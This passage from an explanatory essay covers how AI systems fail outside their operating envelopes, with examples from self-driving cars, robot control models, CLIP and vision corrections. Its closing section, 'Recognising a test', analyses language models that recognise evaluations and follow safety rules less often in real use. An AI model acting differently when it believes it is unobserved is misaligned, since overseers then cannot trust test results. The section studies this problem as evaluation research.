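To find the cause, the researchers divided another dataset by the kind of object shown, which gave them subgroups without a strong spurious feature. For five of the methods, the average correlation was between 0.64 and 0.79 in every subgroup. Spurious features are therefore a likely cause of the failures, since small or unusual groups are not enough to make the methods fail. If every network has learned to label blond people as women, the networks will all give the same wrong answer for a blond man with high confidence. Each worst-group test used only 30 networks, though (six types with five random seeds each),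 so the exact correlations are less reliable than the overall pattern.

As with accuracy on the line, a method can rank networks correctly even when every network is outside its envelope. If it predicts 95, 90 and 85 percent for three networks whose true accuracies are 70, 65 and 60 percent, ρ is still 1. In one test on artificially damaged images, NI's rankings also became less accurate as the damage became more severe, which is when users would most need them.

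No method that uses only unlabelled images can work in every setting, because none can detect a new labelling rule such as the one for people walking bicycles. One remedy is to label some images. If measured accuracy is 80 percent, the 95 percent margin of error is about 8 percentage points with 100 randomly chosen images from the new hospital, and about 4 with 400. Labelling is often practical before a system goes into use, but it is too slow to provide a warning in the second before a car hits something.

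### What a system can do after an alarm

An alarm helps only if the system, or someone supervising it, can do something safer than continue. A car that detects trouble in the fast lane of a freeway may have no good option, since stopping there is dangerous too. An aircraft close to landing has even fewer alternatives than the car.

Waymo met a version of this problem in April 2026, when an empty taxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The taxi detected water that might be impassable, slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Its response was inadequate even though detection had worked. On the same day, Waymo shrank the declared envelope as an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected cars away from fast roads with a raised risk of flooding. This remedy doesn't rely on a car detecting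 water when it reaches it, but it also keeps cars off some roads that are dry.

The best reply to the objection is that engineers can often build a fallback in advance. Speed is itself an operating condition, and the car controls it. Suppose a car takes half a second to react and brakes at 6 metres per second squared. Its stopping distance at speed v is

0.5v + v² / 12,

or about 85 metres at 65 mph and 22 metres at 30 mph. If fog cuts the distance at which the detector recognises a pedestrian from 120 metres to 40, the car can no longer stop in time at 65 mph but still can at 30. By slowing down it gets back inside its envelope without any improvement to the detector.

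A different sensor can also help when the camera's images look abnormal. Radar can support emergency braking because it measures the distance to a vehicle even in darkness or fog, but it cannot read a ramp closure sign. A second camera network may fail in the same conditions as the first. In other fields, the fallback may be a person or an older method, such as a radiologist who reads the X-ray or a physics-based model to which a forecaster gives more weight.

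Whether a fallback is worth using depends on its cost, C, the cost of a failure, L, and the probability p that the system will fail if it carries on after an alarm. If the fallback reliably prevents the failure, it pays when

p · L > C.

With the invented counts above, 40 of 100 alarms precede an error, so p is 0.4. If a failure is ten times as bad as slowing down, carrying on has an expected harm of 4, compared with 1 for slowing down, so the car should slow down at every alarm. If its only option is to stop in a live lane, with a harm of 5, it should carry on. Even a mediocre detector is therefore useful when the fallback does little harm, but a more harmful fallback requires a detector that responds to likely failure and not just to novelty.

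Waymo's June software included a simple fallback that slowed the car when the software detected a possible construction zone. The fallback gives no protection if the software misclassifies closed lanes as an open road.

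## Whether broader training widens the envelope

Besides adding monitors and fallbacks, which leave the operating envelope unchanged, engineers can try to widen it by training on more varied data. There is a good case that this has already worked.

Many of the networks that failed in earlier sections had narrow training sets, such as X-rays from two hospitals, photographs from a few camera traps or forty simulated tasks filmed from one position. Data from a large part of the internet include fog, surgical ink, odd camera angles and reflective clothing, so few ordinary conditions are new to a model trained on them. Engineers also don't have to list the variables that matter. The data vary in countless ways that nobody has named, and if a model learns to cope with all of them, its engineers never have to discover that, for example, the spacing of traffic cones affects performance. On this view,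 operating envelopes were narrow because datasets were small.

### Language models in control of robots

Some of the best recent evidence for this view comes from robotics. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general-purpose language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model had five practice episodes for each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task ten times, with a different room, lighting, layout and task details each time, such as the melody to play on a toy piano. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

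Success depended heavily on the task. Astra never failed at the piano, the abacus or fitting a part onto a cart, and these three tasks account for 30 of its 61 successes. Together, the models placed only five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and none put any laundry into the washing machine. With a threshold of 80 percent, Astra's envelope includes a range of rooms and lighting for the piano but no conditions for the laundry. Since the room, lighting and layout all changed together, the scores can't show how much each change reduced performance.

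Robot systems are improving fast. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from Playground, a company that sells robot evaluations, tracks the share of benchmark tasks that the best system completes at least 80 percent of the time. The share rose from 17 to 25 percent in a year, then to 43 percent in the next three months. Language models now rank first and second in the company's index, ahead of every system designed for robots, though most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

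*GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, reports tests by the company XDOF on real two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. GPT-6 Astra had an average success rate of 19.6 percent, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 41.2 percent two months later. The newer model also unfolded a T-shirt, which earlier models had failed to do in 143 attempts. Greater skill doesn't necessarily widen the envelope, though, because a system that improves from 20 to 41 percent on a task is still far below a threshold of 80 percent.

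The way a model is connected to a robot is one of its operating conditions. Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control a robot's joints directly, but could complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller or used simple orientation tools. A success rate measured with one type of connection may therefore be a poor predictor of the rate with another.

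### Brackets on a production line

Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced a new vision-language-action (VLA) model from Google DeepMind. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept project that tested the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik humanoid robots picked up loose metal brackets and sorted them into containers with a 96 percent success rate.

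Apptronik's chief executive said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only a little on the real production line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The companies did not disclose the number of trials. If there were 50, the 95 percent interval would run from about 87 to 99 percent. With 5,000, it would be about one percentage point wide.

These trials support a narrower claim than the one about eras. The robots handled one kind of part in a setting the plant controls, after engineers had trained the model further. Broad training may well be why a few weeks were enough, but the 96 percent figure doesn't show how the robots would do with other parts in another factory.

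The previous version's success rate varied widely even on simple tasks. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports that an Apollo humanoid picked up objects from a shelf in 76.3 percent of attempts, from a table in 68.4 percent and from the floor in 45.7 percent. With a different pair of hands, it succeeded in 92 percent of attempts to unscrew a light bulb but only 36 percent of attempts to install one.

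### Coverage or generalisation

A broadly trained model may work in a given condition because its training data covered that condition, or because it learned something that also applies to conditions missing from the data. The difference matters for variables that nobody suspects of affecting performance. If coverage explains the success, engineers can trust the model in a condition they didn't think of only if the data happened to include it, so they still need to know what their data contains.

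Researchers first had to face this question on a large scale in 2021, when Radford and colleagues at OpenAI introduced CLIP, a model trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible labels, so it can classify ImageNet's test images without training on ImageNet's own examples. Radford and colleagues compared it with ResNet-101, a standard network that was equally accurate on ImageNet. The table gives accuracy in percent.

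| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| New photographs collected in the same way | 64.3 | 70.1 |
| Objects in unusual settings and positions (ObjectNet) | 32.6 | 72.3 |
| Sketches | 25.2 | 60.2 |
| Paintings, cartoons and other renditions | 37.7 | 88.9 |

CLIP was a clear exception to "accuracy on the line", scoring up to 51 points higher on other image collections than a model with the same ImageNet score. This advantage was easy to reduce, however. When the researchers fitted a new classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training images, accuracy rose by about nine points on ImageNet but fell slightly on average across the other collections.

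In 2022, Alex Fang and colleagues investigated why CLIP was more robust than ordinary classifiers. CLIP differed from them in the size and variety of its training data, its use of language during training and testing, and its loss function. The researchers recovered the original captions of several hundred thousand ImageNet images and trained a CLIP-style model on them. This model was no more robust than an ordinary ImageNet classifier, so captions alone could not explain CLIP's robustness. They concluded that CLIP's more diverse training data accounted for nearly all of the gain.

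Both explanations are still possible, because diverse data might contain sketches. Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested this by removing data and retraining, as Sun and colleagues did with cyclones. In 2023 they took a public collection of internet images and removed those most similar to the test images, until the test images were no closer to the training data than they are to ImageNet. When CLIP was retrained on the remaining images, its accuracy fell on some tests but stayed high overall. In 2024 they separated natural photographs from renditions such as drawings and paintings. Models trained on only one of these groups did much worse on the other, and the researchers concluded that a significant part of CLIP's apparent generalisation came from training examples in the test styles.

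The two results are consistent if a model can generalise from some sketches to very different sketches, but much less well from photographs to sketches. Similarly, the weather networks needed examples of strong cyclones, but the examples could come from another ocean.

If a model needs some examples of each kind of condition, the rare kinds are a problem. Udandarao and colleagues counted in 2024 how often various concepts appeared in five collections of training images, and compared the counts with the accuracy of 34 models. Accuracy rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the count:

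accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(n).

If b were 10 percentage points (an invented figure), going from 100 examples to 1,000 would add 10 points, and the next 10 points would require another 9,000 examples. The study counted concepts such as kinds of object, so the slope for a condition such as a wet lens could be quite different. But if a similar rule holds, collecting more data at random is an inefficient way to cover rare conditions.

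Robot developers have also widened the range of tasks their robots can do by adding examples. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of challenges says he expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. The company Physical Intelligence did both with cameras alone. "Apparently you just throw more video demonstrations at it, and it works," he said.

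### Why undisclosed data hides the answer

Mayilvahanan and colleagues could remove the sketches because the dataset was public. For most leading models, outsiders cannot check whether the training data included a given condition, and they cannot retrain the model without it.

Suppose an image classifier correctly classifies 90 percent of foggy images. This result is very little evidence about how it would handle dust storms if its developer trained it on a million pictures of fog. It is more likely to cope with dust if the training data contained no fog, because it has then probably learned something about poor visibility in general. The test score is the same in both cases, and even the developer may struggle to tell which one applies, because a search of the training data for fog could miss steam, mist or badly faded photographs.

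Published tests make the problem worse, since developers may collect the questions and answers along with other text from the internet. One way around this is to alter a familiar problem so that the original answer no longer helps.

In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues built GSM-Symbolic by turning school arithmetic problems into templates and filling in new names and numbers. Every language model they tested did worse when the numbers changed. In a related test, they added a clause that sounded relevant but didn't affect the answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 65 percent. Those models are now far out of date, and current ones solve much harder mathematics, so the size of these drops doesn't describe current models. In the same year, Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match a popular public test. Some models did worse on the new problems, which suggests that they had partly memorised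 the public ones, but the strongest models of the time showed little difference.

The design is still useful because if a change doesn't alter the reasoning required and performance drops anyway, the model was probably relying on something the change disturbed. But a tester has to check that the new version isn't simply harder, because of larger numbers, for example.

### Rotating a banana

In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to real robot arms. In one scenario, they trained each model to rotate a carrot by 90 degrees and to move a banana back by 5 cm, with 16 demonstrations of each. They then tested each model on new pairings of the same objects and movements, rotating the banana and moving the carrot.

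A model earned one point each for going to the right object, performing the right action and completing the task. The table gives the average percentage of points earned over four scenarios, with six runs for each combination.

| Model | Pairs from training | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|
| OTTER | 93.8 | 30.6 |
| π₀.₅ | 95.8 | 38.2 |
| w²VLA | 95.1 | 91.7 |

OTTER and π₀.₅ scored roughly 33 percent, which is the score for a robot that goes to the right object and then does the wrong thing. When the instruction was to rotate the banana, they usually moved it back. In the demonstrations, the object always determined the action, so the models could ignore the part of the instruction that named the action.

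π₀.₅ is a broadly trained model with about 3.3 billion parameters and a large amount of robot data behind it. A final stage with 32 demonstrations was still enough to teach it a shortcut. CLIP similarly lost some of its robustness when researchers fitted it to ImageNet. Breadth in an early stage of training may therefore be of little help if the last stage is narrow, and most companies that adapt a general model to their own task have far less data than its original developer.

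The arrangement is the same as training on foggy cars and clear trucks. Mahajan and colleagues proved that no method can guarantee success on foggy trucks after such training. The team's own model, w²VLA, succeeded because its design builds in an assumption that the data don't provide. One part of the model locates the object and another represents the action, and training hides visual detail at random so that the object's appearance is a less reliable clue. Without this random hiding, the score for swapped pairs in one scenario fell from 94.4 to 58.3 percent.

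### Algorithms for unfamiliar conditions

Instead of collecting more data, engineers might use a training algorithm designed for new conditions. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested this approach in 2020 with DomainBed, a shared testing framework. They trained each algorithm on several settings, such as photographs, cartoons and paintings, and then tested it on one they had left out. They compared fourteen algorithms on seven collections of images. When all were tuned equally carefully, none beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average.

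Choosing between trained versions of a network is part of the difficulty, because scores on data held out from the training conditions may favour the wrong one. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argued that an algorithm meant to work in new conditions is incomplete without a rule for making this choice.

Corrections aimed at a known difference, such as Aguilar and colleagues' conversion of tissue images to a common stain, have done better. DomainBed's algorithms were supposed to work even when the difference was unknown.

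### Correcting for a moved camera

LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-RIG showed that moving a camera can badly disrupt a robot. In *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue that the move distorts the features that the vision component passes on, while the rest of the model remains capable of the task.

They tested this on π₀.₅, whose vision component turns each patch of an image into a list of 2,048 numbers, F. Their smallest correction multiplies each number by a learned factor and adds a learned offset:

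F̂ = (1 + γ) ⊙ F + β.

The symbol ⊙ denotes number-by-number multiplication. The same γ and β apply to every patch, so there are only 4,096 values to learn. Li and colleagues froze the rest of the model and learned these values from one human demonstration of each task, filmed from the new position. Success in simulation rose from 48.5 to 87.1 percent. A larger correction, with 4.7 million parameters inside the vision component, reached 90.8 percent.

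The model must already have had most of the skill, since 4,096 numbers could hardly encode forty tasks. But the correction requires a demonstration from the new position, so it makes the original envelope easy to move but no wider. Li and colleagues also tried the method on a real arm with five tasks and report consistent success, though mostly with examples rather than measured rates.

They compared it with a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on the varied scenes of LIBERO-Plus. The table gives success rates in percent for three sizes of camera change.

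| Approach | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on many variations | 88.1 | 65.5 | 42.1 |
| π₀.₅, with the larger correction | 94.6 | 90.0 | 87.9 |

The model with varied training did nearly as well as π₀.₅ for small changes but much worse for large ones. The two models differ in other ways, and only π₀.₅ had a demonstration from the new position, so the table mainly shows how much that demonstration can help.

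Adaptation of this kind can help with unsuspected variables because nobody has to identify the variable first. If a robot does badly at a new site for reasons no one understands, its operators can still record demonstrations there and adapt the model. This is more promising for a condition that stays the same, such as an oddly mounted camera, than for one that comes and goes, such as water on the lens. It also requires someone to notice the poor performance.

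Li and colleagues' theoretical argument applies only when the features change but the right action stays the same. This is true when a camera has moved, but not when an arm has a calibration error, because the error changes the right command for a given image. Consistent with this, Cui and colleagues found that extra training on visual variations had almost no effect on performance under latent faults.

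### Tolerant of everything except the camera

Tsagkas and colleagues also trained w²VLA on all 40 LIBERO tasks and tested it on LIBERO-Plus. It has 56 million trained parameters, and it relies on two frozen vision networks, one of them a successor to CLIP. These are its success rates in percent, beside those that the paper quotes for π₀.₅:

| Condition changed | w²VLA | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.6 | 96.9 |
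| Wording | 88.6 | 86.5 |
| Image noise | 88.1 | 86.7 |
| Background | 87.5 | 95.2 |
| Lighting | 87.0 | 96.1 |
| Object layout | 67.3 | 86.0 |
| Arm's starting position | 59.9 | 76.6 |
| Camera view | 9.8 | 72.0 |

An engineer who had tested only wording, noise, background and lighting would have seen a loss of at most 1.6 points, and could reasonably have concluded that the model tolerates visual changes in general.

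Some of this tolerance came from outside the model. A separate planner converts reworded instructions into the same standard commands, so w²VLA never receives the new wording. Because several of LIBERO's objects look nothing like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), the simulator also supplied the objects' true outlines, which a robot in a kitchen would have to find itself.

Tsagkas and colleagues attribute the camera failure to how w²VLA represents location. The model receives a map of where the object is in the image and learns which hand movement goes with each position on that map. When the camera moves, the same position in the image corresponds to a different place on the table. Broad training of the vision networks doesn't help, because the hand will go to the wrong place even when they locate the object correctly in the image. The researchers suggest expressing the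 location in three-dimensional coordinates relative to the robot, or training the part that produces movements on robot data with many viewpoints.

Li and colleagues instead attribute the fault to a misaligned vision component in an otherwise sound model. Both explanations could be right about their own models. π₀.₅ was trained on much more varied robot data, which may be why a simple correction was enough. Neither paper tests that correction on w²VLA.

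The two papers also report very different figures for the uncorrected π₀.₅ with a moved camera, 48.5 and 72.0 percent, but they used different sets of camera positions. A claim that a model is robust to camera changes therefore means little unless it specifies the range of changes, as the definition of a performance-relevant variable requires.

### Recognising a test

A language model's recognition that it is being tested is an operating condition that engineers can easily overlook, like the punctuation of a prompt. OpenAI's November 2026 system card (a safety report) for its GPT-6.2 models describes more signs of such recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra.

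If recognition changes a model's behaviour, a test and ordinary use differ in a relevant variable even when every listed condition is the same. Suppose a model follows its safety rules 99 percent of the time when it takes a situation for a test and 95 percent of the time otherwise. Suppose also that it recognises 80 percent of tests and mistakes 10 percent of real situations for tests. (All these numbers are invented.) Testers will then measure

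0.8 × 99 + 0.2 × 95 = 98.2 percent,

while the rate in use is

0.1 × 99 + 0.9 × 95 = 95.4 percent.

The model breaks its rules about two and a half times as often in use as in the tests. The error has the same form as the one caused by an unrecorded wet lens, except that here the unrecorded variable depends on whether the model is being tested.

A model may recognise that it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. To measure the effect of recognition, researchers have to vary it while holding the task fixed. They can make tests more realistic, though this may also change the task, or they can intervene inside the model. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers identified internal patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were associated with recognising a test, suppressed them and ran the tests again. Misbehaviour became somewhat more common in some cases, which suggests that recognition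 affected that model's behaviour. The size of the effect is uncertain because suppressing the patterns may also have disrupted other processes in the model.

Broader training probably makes this problem worse. A network trained only to detect pneumonia does not need to distinguish a test from routine hospital use. But training on much of the internet exposes a model to many descriptions of AI evaluations, so the same data that make it familiar with more conditions also give it the means to distinguish tests from real use.
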